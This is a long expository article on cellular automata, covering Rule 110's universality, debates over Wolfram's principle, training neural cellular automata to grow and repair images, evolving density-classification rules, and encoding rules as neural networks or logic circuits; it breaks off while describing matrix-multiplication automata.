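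This is why the speed of the simulation matters. While the only known construction for Rule 110 was exponentially slow, its universality was compatible with an exponential shortcut. Neary and Woods's theorem rules out such a shortcut in parallel computing if P and NC differ. Formal irreducibility, which remains a conjecture for Rule 110, is a much stronger claim because it covers almost all starting states and also rules out modest speedups.

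Even an irreducible system may have some predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, grouped Rule 110's cells into blocks and kept only some of the information about each block. In one case, the simplified description followed Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0, because it recorded only whether a block contained certain patterns that cannot appear late in a run. One of these patterns can occur only in the first 12 steps. The omitted details are as hard to predict as before.

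### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's broader principle, as quoted in Runestone Academy's *Universality*, holds that almost all processes that are "not obviously simple" are computations of equivalent sophistication. This goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which sets a limit on what any step-by-step procedure can compute. It claims that most systems with complex behaviour reach that limit without being designed to.

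Wolfram also applies the principle to simple starting conditions. He points out that a universality proof shows only that some starting condition leads to a sophisticated computation. The principle implies that the irregular pattern Rule 110 produces from a single 1 should be just as sophisticated. Cook's proof supports the general idea, since hardly anyone would have expected such a simple rule to be universal. But the proof uses an elaborate starting row, so it is not evidence for the claim about simple starting conditions.

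Sutner (2009), in *Cellular Automata, Decidability and Phasespace*, calls the principle "vaguely worded", and it has no agreed formal version to prove. Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, regards it as the conventional wisdom of theoretical computer science and questions its practical value. Tiny universal machines need very complicated encodings of their input. Aaronson asks whether an extremely short program can solve a problem of interest, such as multiplying matrices, with the input in a standard form. If not, the search for a suitable program becomes an equally hopeless search for a suitable encoding.

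Later work answers part of this objection by showing that a program can translate any Turing machine and its input into a starting row for Rule 110 in polynomial time, so nobody has to search for an encoding. But the starting row then contains the Turing machine's whole program, so the simplicity of the rule does not make the problem easier to solve.

Aaronson also examined Wolfram's suggestion that very simple automata should give rise to NP-complete problems. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Aaronson considered the problem of deciding whether some starting row of a permitted form leads to a given final row of n cells in exactly t steps, where t is polynomial in n. Universality seems to make this problem NP-complete, since Rule 110 could check a proposed solution and then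 erase it. But in 2002 the argument failed because the only known way to simulate a Turing machine with Rule 110 was exponentially slow. In 2006 Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can do this with only a polynomial slowdown.

Even so, most cases of the problem are easy. There are 2ⁿ possible starting rows and as many possible final rows, so a random final row has on average one starting row that leads to it in t steps. A program can usually trace all the candidates backwards and check them. The difficulty of the worst cases is therefore weak evidence about typical cases, which the principle is mainly about.

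### Systems between decidable and universal

If the principle held without exception, every system would be either simple or as powerful as a universal machine. But Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik had already independently constructed systems in between in 1956, with halting problems that are undecidable but easier than a universal machine's. Easier here means that even a device that always answered such a problem correctly could not solve the universal machine's halting problem. These problems are said to have intermediate degree. Sutner showed that cellular automata can have any of these intermediate degrees.

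Wolfram replies in *Intermediate degrees* (Wolfram Science) that such results concern only a system's final output. Friedberg and Muchnik's construction works through a list of all programs and arranges its output so that each program eventually gives a wrong answer about that output. It has to run the programs to do this, so it contains universal components. An observer who could see every step would find as much computation in it as in any universal machine.

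Sutner (2011), in *Computational processes, observers and Turing incompleteness*, made this reply precise by formally defining a computational process, and proved that the standard method behind Friedberg and Muchnik's result cannot show that an intermediate process exists under this definition. That supports Wolfram's reply, but another method might still produce one.

Because the principle is limited to "almost all" cases, isolated counterexamples also don't refute it, especially if they are artificial. Spector (2020), in *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence*, asked whether anyone knew a natural example of an intermediate degree, or a definition of "natural" under which one could prove that no natural example exists.

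## Growing neural cellular automata: training a local rule by gradient descent

In Life and Rule 110, the rule is fixed and nearly all the design work goes into the starting configuration. With neural cellular automata, the work goes into the rule instead. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) used gradient descent to find a rule that turns a single live cell into a chosen picture, such as a green gecko. They wanted a local rule that could both grow a pattern and repair it, inspired by how the cells of an embryo build a whole body by communicating with their neighbours and how salamanders can regrow lost limbs.

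### One update, step by step

Each cell's state consists of 16 numbers, called channels. Four are the cell's red, green, blue and alpha (opacity) values. The other 12 are hidden channels with no preset meaning. Since all cells share one rule, a cell in the gecko's tail can behave differently from one in its head only because the numbers in and around it differ.

The first part of the rule is the perception module, P, which collects information from the 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It applies three fixed filters to every channel. One passes on the cell's own value. The other two, known as Sobel filters, measure how the channel changes across the neighbourhood:

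```
left to right       top to bottom
-1   0   1          -1  -2  -1
-2   0   2           0   0   0
-1   0   1           1   2   1
```

Suppose a channel is 1 in the starting cell and 0 everywhere else. The two filters give 2 and 0 for the cell just to its left, −2 and 0 for the cell just to its right, and 0 and 2 for the cell just above it. The results therefore indicate the direction of the starting cell. The filters also build a fixed left and right into the rule. *Isotropic Neural Cellular Automata*, a follow-up from Google, points out that turning the grid by 180° reverses the sign of both Sobel outputs.

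Applying three filters to 16 channels gives 48 numbers per cell. The update module, U, is a small network that turns these into 16 changes, one for each channel. Its first layer computes 128 weighted sums and replaces negative results with 0. The second layer combines the 128 results into the 16 changes, which can be positive or negative. The first layer has 48 × 128 weights and 128 added constants, and the second has 128 × 16 weights and 16 constants, for a total of 8,336 trainable parameters. Training starts with the second layer's weights at 0, so the untrained rule leaves every cell unchanged.

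A random mask, M, then selects the cells that update. It is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, independently for each cell and step. Mordvintsev and colleagues chose this because simultaneous updates would require a global clock, which a self-organising system would not be expected to have. The central equation is:

new state = old state + M × U(P(old state))

One more operation removes dead cells. A cell counts as living if its own alpha or that of any of its eight neighbours is above 0.1. If a cell fails this test before or after the update, all 16 of its channels become 0. A pattern can therefore spread by at most one cell per step, and an empty grid stays empty. The test after the update depends on the neighbours' new alpha values, which depend on their own neighbours. Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026) note in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* that the complete rule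 therefore has a radius of up to two.

For a picture 40 cells wide with a margin of 16 cells on each side, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Numbers per cell | Numbers on a 72 × 72 grid |
|---|---|---|
| State | 16 | 82,944 |
| Output of P | 48 | 248,832 |
| First layer of U | 128 | 663,552 |
| Output of U | 16 | 82,944 |
| Random mask | 1 | 5,184 |

### Training through every step

Each training run starts from a seed, a single cell with its colours at 0 and its other 13 channels at 1. The program applies the rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, then computes the loss that training tries to reduce, which is the average squared difference between the four visible channels and the target picture. The loss excludes the hidden channels, so the rule can use them freely.

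The final picture depends on the weights through every step, because the rule uses the same weights each time. Backpropagation through time accounts for all of these effects. It starts from the loss and works backwards, computing how the loss depends on the state one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. Write L for the loss, w for the weights, sₜ for the state after t steps and T for the last step. The gradient is the sum, over every step t, of

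(dL/ds_T) × (ds_T/ds_T₋₁) × … × (dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ) × (∂sₜ/∂w)

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights at step t. The factors before it describe how a small change at that step would affect the final picture. Zuo and colleagues trained each of their models on 8,000 batches of eight rollouts.

### Why a finished pattern drifts

This procedure tests the picture only between steps 64 and 96, so it doesn't constrain what the rule does afterwards. The hidden channels may still be changing when the picture looks finished, and those changes can later alter the colours. In the first experiment by Mordvintsev and colleagues, some patterns exploded, some decayed, and a few happened to be almost stable.

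"Growing Neural Cellular Automata" describes the problem in terms of dynamical systems. Training had found a path from the seed to the target, but holding the pattern requires an attractor, a state or group of states to which nearby states return. A rule can learn such an attractor only if training includes states near the target.

The sample pool stores 1,024 states from earlier rollouts. Each training step draws a batch from the pool, replaces the worst state with a fresh seed, runs the rule for another 64 to 96 steps, and returns the results to the pool. The rule must therefore preserve pictures it has already grown and correct its own errors, while the fresh seeds keep training it to grow pictures from scratch.

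The pool also provides long runs without backpropagation through their full length. In each batch of eight, one rollout begins from a seed, so a pattern goes through eight rollouts on average before a seed replaces it. That is about 640 steps, but the gradient goes back at most 96.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also trained the rule to repair damage. They erased parts of some patterns in the pool before running the rule but kept the target the same, so the rule could reduce the loss only by growing the missing parts back.

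Zuo and colleagues compared the three methods using the same network and settings. They trained five models per method on a picture of a flower and five on a heart. For damage training, they erased a circular area from half of each batch. The table gives median errors and the average recovery 80 steps after new damage. A recovery of 100% means the error returned to its pre-damage level, 0% means no improvement, and a negative figure means the picture got worse.

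| Training | Picture | Error at step 96 | Error at step 4,096 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | flower | 0.000066 | 0.26 | −46% |
| Seed only | heart | 0.000019 | 0.34 | −46% |
| Pool | flower | 0.00011 | 0.00065 | −7% |
| Pool | heart | 0.000061 | 0.000085 | +4% |
| Pool and damage | flower | 0.00043 | 0.00070 | +85% |
| Pool and damage | heart | 0.00057 | 0.0013 | +99% |

The models trained only from the seed had the smallest errors at step 96 but by far the largest at step 4,096. By then, eight of these ten models no longer produced their picture, while all 20 of the others still did. A low error at step 96 therefore does not predict a low error later.

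The 2020 article reported that models trained with a pool often gained some ability to repair themselves, even when they were not damaged during training. Zuo and colleagues found almost no such ability on average, so reliable repair seems to require deliberate damage during training.

Spitznagel and Keuper found a similar pattern with a single network that grows any of five emojis. Recovery after damage was −196% without a pool and 59% with one. They damaged states from the pool during training, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the pool from the effect of training on damaged states.

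The pool matters for other tasks too. In one experiment, an automaton learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, with every cell giving its own answer. Without a pool, accuracy fell from 44% within the trained number of steps to 8% at step 300, below the 10% expected from guessing. With a pool, it rose from 41% to 46%.

### Memory

Backpropagation through time needs the intermediate results of every step, because each factor in the gradient depends on them. The state, the output of P and the first layer of U in the table above together contain about a million numbers. At four bytes each, storing them for 96 steps and eight rollouts takes about 3 GB, compared with 33 kB for the 8,336 parameters.

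A model with few parameters can therefore take a lot of memory and time to train. Spitznagel and Keuper compared a neural cellular automaton with a U-Net, a standard convolutional network that processes the whole image in one pass. The automaton had 19,376 parameters and the U-Net had 2.8 million. On 64 × 64 images, with the automaton running for 32 steps, training it took 14 times as much memory as training the U-Net, and each training step took eight times as long.

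Doubling the width of the grid increases the memory needed for training about eightfold, because there are four times as many cells and a signal needs twice as many steps to cross the grid. Training on a single 256 × 256 image with 128 steps used 14.3 GB, and a 512 × 512 image did not fit on a 24 GB graphics card. Running the trained rule on the smaller image used only 0.4 GB, because a program can discard each state once it has computed the next.

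One remedy is gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the states and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. For 96 steps, a program could store every twelfth state and recompute 12 steps at a time. It would then hold about 20 states at once instead of 96, but it would run the rule roughly twice as many times.

Another option is to run the automaton on a compressed version of the image. In Spitznagel and Keuper's version, a separately trained network shrinks the image by a factor of eight in each direction, and a second network expands the result. A 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid that needs only 16 steps, and training memory falls to 0.47 GB, about a thirtieth of the original amount. Images of 1,024 × 1,024 also fit on the same card. But the compression and expansion networks do part of the computation, and each cell represents an 8 × 8 block of pixels.

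*A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues, 2026) uses a third approach, taken from an earlier system called Med-NCA. One automaton processes a small version of a medical scan, and another refines the result at higher resolution. Training the second automaton on random patches saves memory. The 211,000-parameter model outlines organs in body scans. On the 15 structures it was trained to find, its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines by 84.5% on average, compared with 75.8% for MedSAM, a general model with 93.7 million parameters. On six new structures, MedSAM did better, with 73.4% overlap compared with 60.4%.

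### Unstable gradients

The gradient contains long products, which can grow or shrink very quickly. If each step multiplies the effect of a small change by 1.05, then 96 steps multiply it by about 108. With a factor of 0.95, less than 1% of the effect remains. A slight change in the rule can therefore turn a useful gradient into an enormous or negligible one.

Mordvintsev and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the loss late in training. They reduced the problem by rescaling the gradient of each group of weights to a fixed length, so that only its direction mattered. Spitznagel and Keuper's software library, NCAtorch, offers gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a limit, and schedules that shrink the weight changes over time. For textures, they also add an overflow penalty to the loss to discourage values from building up over a long run. The penalty is zero while colours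 stay between 0 and 1 and hidden channels between −1 and 1, and it grows with the distance outside those ranges.

Random updates can also help. Zuo and colleagues trained ten models with a pool, updating half of the cells at each step, and all ten learned their picture. When every cell updated at every step, only three of ten succeeded, and six of the seven failures ended with an empty grid. It is hard to recover from an empty grid because small changes to the weights leave it empty, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement.

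In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, random updates made training more reliable but were not essential. The team retrained two failed configurations with smaller weight changes, and all four attempts succeeded without random updates. All ten models trained with random updates also kept their picture for 4,096 steps when every cell updated at once, so the finished rules did not depend on randomness.

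Randomness does not always make a rule more stable. Under a rule that reverses the sign of a cell's value at every update, 1 becomes −1 and then 1 again. If all cells start at 1 and half of them update, the average falls to 0 after one step, yet every cell is still at 1 or −1. Zuo and colleagues derived an exact stability test for simple linear rules that accounts for both the average and the spread. In simulations of a diffusion rule, a test based on the average alone wrongly classified four of 25 settings as stable. Zuo and colleagues do not claim that this analysis explains the failures in training.

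### Slow communication

Because of the light cone, a pattern that grows from the centre of a 72-cell grid needs at least 36 steps to reach the edge. It usually needs more because each cell skips about half of its updates. Too few steps make the task impossible, but more steps use more memory and lengthen the products in the gradient.

Wider perception lets information travel further in each step. Spitznagel and Keuper combined an ordinary 3 × 3 filter with a 5 × 5 filter whose 25 cells are spread over a 9 × 9 area, which raises the perception radius from one to four. Recovery from damage rose from 59% with a learned 3 × 3 filter alone to 98% with the combination. They conclude that wider or more flexible perception consistently improves repair, but fixed Sobel filters recovered 85% with the same 3 × 3 reach as the learned filter. The combined model also had three times as many parameters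 as the learned 3 × 3 model, so its wider reach is only one possible reason for the improvement.

Wider perception also makes the model less like a cellular automaton. *Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), a study of high-resolution images, argues that large filters and global operations either run too slowly on small devices or undermine the locality behind the model's self-organisation. It instead keeps the automaton on a coarse 128 × 128 grid. As with compressed images, the automaton handles the overall arrangement, and a separate small network fills in the detail between cells. The same trained model can produce images 1,024 or 8,192 pixels wide.

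### What differs from a classical automaton

A convolutional network can reproduce any classical cellular automaton exactly, but a growing neural cellular automaton describes each cell with 16 real numbers instead of one of a few discrete states. The rule of Life is a table with 512 entries, one for each pattern of nine cells. A growing automaton's perception module also takes nine cells as input, but they contain 144 real numbers, so nobody can list every case. *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata* (Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues, 2026) describes poor interpretability as a trade-off for being able to train such systems.

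The weights have some usable structure. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) used a 67 × 67 grid with 32 channels and 12,416 parameters. They note that uncoordinated changes to the weights of such models typically disrupt their behaviour. But a coordinated change described by only 320 numbers stretched a fish along one axis by an adjustable amount. The same change also stretched a lizard and a fire extinguisher, provided that their models had been built from the same base weights. A first attempt to find a similar change that would add the ability to regenerate did not produce one that worked generally.

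Continuous states also make it harder to tell when a pattern has stopped changing. A still pattern in Life is a fixed point, meaning that no cell changes from one step to the next. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three gecko models with a pool and damage, and updated every cell at every step to remove the randomness. One model formed its picture by step 60, but its state kept shifting slightly until about step 1,000. All three kept oscillating, by amounts too small to see in the picture, instead of settling at a fixed point. Severe damage could push a model into a second, separate pattern of behaviour.

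Random updates are another difference, because two runs of the same rule from the same seed pass through different states. A classical automaton repeats its run exactly, which allowed Cook to prove that Rule 110's gliders stay aligned forever. Growing automata normally have no such proof. The pool makes long-term stability much more likely, but the evidence for that stability comes from running the model and measuring the result. Zuo and colleagues tested their model on two pictures for 4,096 steps, about 43 times the longest single rollout in training.

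## Finding discrete rules from examples

A rule table of 0s and 1s is easier to check than the neural network in a growing automaton, but gradient descent cannot adjust the table directly. So early attempts to find such rules automatically used trial and error.

### Evolving a rule that finds the majority

In the 1990s, Mitchell, James Crutchfield and colleagues worked on a task called density classification. The cells form a ring, and the rule must turn every cell to 1 if the starting row has more 1s than 0s, or to 0 if it has more 0s. A computer can do this easily by counting, but a cellular automaton has no counter, and each cell reads only a small part of the row.

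They used rings of 149 cells, an odd number that rules out ties, and rules of radius 3. A neighbourhood then has seven cells and 128 possible patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The team searched them with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on biological evolution:

1. Create 100 random rule tables, each a string of 128 bits.
2. Run each rule on 100 random starting rows for up to about 300 steps, and score it by the fraction it classifies correctly.
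3. Keep the best 20 tables.
4. Make 80 new tables by joining the first part of one kept table to the rest of another, then flipping two random bits.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new starting rows, for 100 generations.

One run tries only about 8,000 rule tables. Most of the 600 runs ended with a crude rule that fills the ring with 0s unless there is a block of about seven or more 1s, in which case it expands the block. (Some runs ended with the same rule with 0 and 1 exchanged.) These rules scored about 90% during the search because the starting rows ranged evenly from nearly all 0s to nearly all 1s. Rows made by coin flips are much harder, since about two-thirds of them have between 69 and 80 cells set to 1. The table gives the accuracy on 10,000 such rows.

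| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the seven cells (hand-made) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Block-expanding (evolved) | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Signal-based (evolved) | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |

The majority rule soon creates solid regions of 0s and 1s, whose borders then stop moving. The block-expanding rule does no better than guessing on rows of 999 cells, because a row that long nearly always contains a block of seven 1s by chance. Only about 3% of the runs found signal-based rules.

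### How the best rules compare distant regions

In its first few steps, the signal-based rule in the table also divides the row into solid regions. A border with 1s on its left and 0s on its right stays still. At a border with 0s on its left and 1s on its right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s forms and spreads one cell per step in both directions.

Suppose the ring consists of one region of 40 0s and one of 109 1s. After 40 steps, the checkerboard is 80 cells wide, has replaced all the 0s and has reached the still border. The collision turns the border into a new edge that moves right at three cells per step, the maximum for radius 3. The far edge of the checkerboard is still moving right at one cell per step, so the new edge catches up after another 40 steps. Every cell is then 1. If the region of 1s had been shorter than the region of 0s, the checkerboard would have crossed it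 first, and the ring would have ended up all 0s.

The rule thus compares two lengths by timing signals, although no cell holds a count. Mitchell calls the moving edges particles. They play the same role as gliders in Life, but nobody designed their collisions. The evolved rule behaves much like one that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand in 1978. Fukś (1997) reports in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that the hand-designed rule misclassifies about 30% of rows with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

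### Why no rule is perfect

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no single rule can classify every row of every length. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof that begins by showing that a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s.

Suppose a perfect rule turns a repeating block of five cells with three 1s into a block with four. A ring made of 999 copies of the original block followed by 1,000 0s has 2,997 1s and 2,998 0s, so the correct answer is all 0s. The rule must leave a row of 0s unchanged, so the long run of 0s can change only near its ends. After one step, the ring has about 3,996 1s and 1,999 0s. The rule would then have to turn every cell into a 1, which is the wrong answer for the original ring.

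A similar ring exists for any rule that changes the number of 1s in any row. A perfect rule would therefore have to preserve that number. But then it could never turn a row with a single 1 into all 0s, as Chau, Siu and Yan point out in *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*.

Using two rules in succession avoids the problem. Fukś first applies Rule 184, under which each 1 moves right if the next cell is 0. This preserves the number of 1s and spreads them out until only the majority symbol has two equal cells side by side. Rule 232, which gives each cell the majority state of its three-cell neighbourhood, then expands those pairs. Here is a ring of seven cells with four 1s:

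```
start       1 1 1 0 1 0 0
Rule 184    1 1 0 1 0 1 0
Rule 184    1 0 1 0 1 0 1
Rule 232    1 1 0 1 0 1 1
Rule 232    1 1 1 0 1 1 1
Rule 232    1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

After the second step, the only equal neighbours are the 1s at the two ends of the row, which are adjacent on the ring. An observer could already find the answer by looking for equal pairs, so the task is impossible only if every cell must show the answer.

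Randomness also helps. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) describes a family of random rules whose error can be as small as desired, though Bušić and colleagues proved that it can never be zero. They also showed that a simple rule works on an infinite plane where each cell starts as 1 with a fixed probability other than one half. Each cell takes the majority state among itself, the cell above and the cell to its right. The more obvious rule, which takes the majority among a cell and its four neighbours, fails because a 2 × 2 square of 1s surrounded by 0s never changes. The result for the plane does not contradict Land and Belew's theorem, which concerns rules that must give the right answer for every finite starting row.

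### A rule table as a neural network

Evolutionary search treats a rule table as a string of bits. Gilpin (2018) proved in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* that a convolutional network can also represent any such table exactly.

In one of Gilpin's constructions, each neighbourhood that produces a 1 has its own filter. The filter's weights are 1 where the neighbourhood has a 1 and large negative numbers where it has a 0, so with a suitable added constant, only an exact match gives a positive result. Life needs 140 such filters because 140 of its 512 neighbourhoods produce a live cell.

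Many rules have a much shorter form. Write relu(x) for the function that equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 then needs only one filter and three uses of relu:

s = left + 2 × centre + 2 × right

new state = relu(s − 1) − relu(s − 2) − relu(s − 4)

| Neighbourhood | s | relu(s − 1) | relu(s − 2) | relu(s − 4) | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
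| 101 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is exact for 0s and 1s, but it does not correct small errors. Under Rule 110, a single 1 on a background of 0s should grow to the left forever. At each step, the new cell on the left has s equal to twice the value of the cell on its right. If the starting cell is 0.95 instead of 1, the first new cell gets 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, and the next ones get 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. The error doubles each time, so the pattern stops growing after four steps.

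A fourth relu solves this:

new state = 2 relu(s − 1.25) − 2 relu(s − 1.75) − 2 relu(s − 4.25) + 2 relu(s − 4.75)

This function is flat around every whole number from 0 to 5, so it outputs exactly 0 or 1 even if each of the three cells is off by as much as 0.05. This tolerance matters for trained networks because their weights are rarely exact.

### Representing a rule and learning it

Gilpin also trained large networks, with 12 hidden layers of 100 units each, on random two-state rules with a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The training data included each of the 512 neighbourhoods many times. With their outputs rounded to 0 or 1, the networks learned all 2,560 sampled rules perfectly. Narrow networks did not learn reliably. Gilpin notes that learning a rule perfectly requires seeing every neighbourhood, since an arbitrary rule may assign either state to a missing one.

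Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, studied how narrow a network can be. If N is the number of live neighbours and c is the cell's own state, one step of Life is

new state = relu( relu(N + c − 2) − 10 × relu(N + 0.1c − 3) )

The first inner term is positive when a cell has enough live cells in its neighbourhood, and the second cancels it when there are too many. For a live cell with three live neighbours, the result is 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1. A network that computes this needs two 3 × 3 filters, a layer that combines their outputs and a final layer that pushes the result towards 0 or 1, with 25 weights in total. A network for n steps stacks n copies and has 23n + 2 weights.

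Springer and Kenyon hand-picked weights that solve the task perfectly for any n. They then trained networks of the same design from random weights, using a million random 32 × 32 boards and giving only the board n steps later as the target. They trained 64 networks of each size and counted a success only if the network made no errors. Wider networks had several times as many filters in each layer.

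| Steps to predict | Success at the minimal width | Width at which most networks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 3 times the minimum |
| 2 | 0% | 4 times the minimum |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0% | more than 24 times the minimum |

Success depended heavily on the random starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of one weight in a set of starting weights that had led to a solution, about 20% of the retrained networks failed. The density of live cells in the training boards also mattered. When 35% of the cells in every board were alive, 14% of the minimal networks learned one step, about three times as many as at 30%. Springer and Kenyon suggest that boards near 35% density give the network more useful examples because they contain more cases in which a cell lives.

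They see the results as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that large networks train well because they are more likely to contain a small part with lucky starting weights. Learning several steps is also hard because the network is not shown the boards in between. Given consecutive boards, one could train the one-step network, restarting training until it succeeds, and then apply it n times to predict n steps.

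Later work has made at least a single step of Life easier to learn. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) focused on choosing training boards for the minimal network, but never succeeded with three or more steps. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) changed the function applied after each weighted sum. In Life, a cell can be alive at the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, but not if it has four, whereas relu never falls as its input grows. The paper therefore uses polynomials, which can rise and fall. For example, let q = 2N + c, where N is the number of live neighbours and c is 1 if the cell is alive now and 0 otherwise. The cell will be alive exactly when q is 5, 6 or 7, which is when 2.5 − (q − 6)² is positive, so one filter and one quadratic are enough. Researchers have also trained transformers to predict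 automata, and a model called SEAD has learned Rule 110.

### Training logic gates

These networks use real-valued weights to imitate a discrete rule. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), by Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google, instead uses gradient descent to produce a logic circuit. It combines neural cellular automata with the trainable logic gates that Petersen and colleagues developed in 2022.

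A gate with two inputs can compute one of 16 functions, such as AND, OR or XOR. During training, the inputs a and b may be any numbers from 0 to 1, and formulas replace the usual gates:

| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab |
| NOT a | 1 − a |

These formulas agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. Each trainable gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions. For example, a gate that is 70% AND and 30% OR outputs 0.3 for the inputs 1 and 0. If the correct output is 0, gradient descent increases the share of AND. The wiring stays fixed, so training changes only what each gate computes. After training, a step called hardening replaces each mixture with its most heavily weighted function, which leaves an ordinary circuit that operates on 0s and 1s.

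Every cell has a copy of the same circuit. One part compares the cell with its neighbours, and another computes the new state from the results. The circuit outputs the new state directly, whereas a growing automaton adds a small change to the old state.

For Life, Miotti and colleagues trained the circuit on all 512 neighbourhoods. The hardened circuit reproduced the rule perfectly, and 336 of its 3,199 gates did something other than pass on an input. Since the 512 cases make up the whole rule, the circuit is correct on a grid of any size and for any number of steps. Unlike the three-relu formula for Rule 110, it cannot accumulate rounding errors. The experiment did not test generalization, because the training data covered every case, so it mainly shows that gradient descent can turn a complete table into a circuit.

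The pattern tasks were harder because training compared only the final grid with the target, so the circuit had to learn the intermediate steps without examples of them.

| Target | Grid | Bits per cell | Steps | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares | 16 × 16 | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| Lizard | 20 × 20 | 128 | 12 | 577 |
| Diagonal coloured stripes | 14 × 14 | 64 | 30 | 465 |

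The checkerboard had to form from random states. Every cell has the same circuit, so only the edges of the grid can determine where the squares go. The pattern spread from the bottom left corner to the top right. Miotti and colleagues removed the gates that did not affect the output, which left just five. The circuit also worked on a 64 × 64 grid when it ran for 80 steps, enough for a signal to cross the grid.

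When Miotti and colleagues switched off some of the cells, the rest of the checkerboard was not disrupted, and when they switched those cells on again, the pattern repaired itself. In another test, only a random 60% of the cells updated at each step. A circuit trained with simultaneous updates still produced the checkerboard, but one trained with random updates made fewer errors after damage.

The lizard grew from a central seed and also formed correctly on a 40 × 40 grid. Miotti and colleagues suggest that circuits naturally use more gates for more complex patterns. That may be true, but the gate counts are not a fair comparison because they also gave the lizard and stripes larger networks and more bits per cell than the checkerboard. They report that training was numerically unstable and needed extensive tuning, which makes the method hard to extend to larger tasks.

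### Learning by random mutation

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram returned to trial and error with a simpler method than the genetic algorithm. His method changes one random entry in the rule table at a time and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. In one experiment, it found three-state rules, with tables of only 27 entries, whose pattern starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 40 steps.

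Most of his experiments used rule arrays, in which each cell uses one of two rules at each step. This gives the search many more entries to change, but the result is not strictly a cellular automaton. With Rules 4 and 146, mutation found arrays whose patterns last exactly 50 steps. Arrays of AND and XOR gates could also learn the table of any elementary rule that leaves a row of 0s unchanged, including Rule 110.

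In a larger test, the position of a single 1 in the starting row represented a number x, and its final position had to represent a chosen function of x. An array came close to the right function after 50,000 mutations. A search that always made the single change that reduced the error most did worse, because it soon reached a point where no single change helped. Random mutation also keeps changes that make no difference, and these can make later improvements possible.

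Wolfram wrote that backpropagation could not train such an automaton as it stands, a difficulty that soft gates avoid.

He also concludes that training usually finds complicated behaviour that happens to give the right results, with no mechanism that people could recognise. His arrays look like this, but the density rules are a counterexample. A random search also found those rules, but Mitchell and colleagues could explain the best of them with six kinds of border and the collisions between them.

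## Neural cellular automata trained to do matrix arithmetic and digital logic

A growing automaton produces the same picture every time, but in arithmetic the correct output depends on the input, and a single output value can depend on numbers far away on the grid. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata Pytorch* (2020), Peter Whidden trained an automaton to copy a 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 block of random numbers from one place to another. The numbers have to pass from cell to cell, and he could watch them move across the grid in the hidden channels. He then moved on to matrix multiplication.

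Béna, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata*, took up both tasks with a larger goal, which was to train a neural cellular automaton that is universal. They added transposition, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and rotation by 90°. Multiplication is the hardest of these for a local rule. The entry in row i and column j of the product C = AB is

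Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙBₙⱼ

For 8 × 8 matrices, each entry of the product combines a row of A with a column of B, so 16 numbers have to reach the same place.

### One rule and changeable hardware

Every cell applies the same rule, so nothing in the rule directly indicates whether a cell belongs to an input, the output or the space between them. Béna and colleagues therefore gave each cell extra channels, called the hardware, that the rule can read but never change. The ordinary channels hold the numbers being processed and make up the changing state.

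The rule contains several small networks side by side. Each one reads the cell's neighbourhood and proposes a change to the state, V₁, V₂ and so on up to V_N. The cell's hardware, a list of numbers I, determines how to mix them:

α = softmax( I × W / T )

new state = old state + α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + α_N V_N

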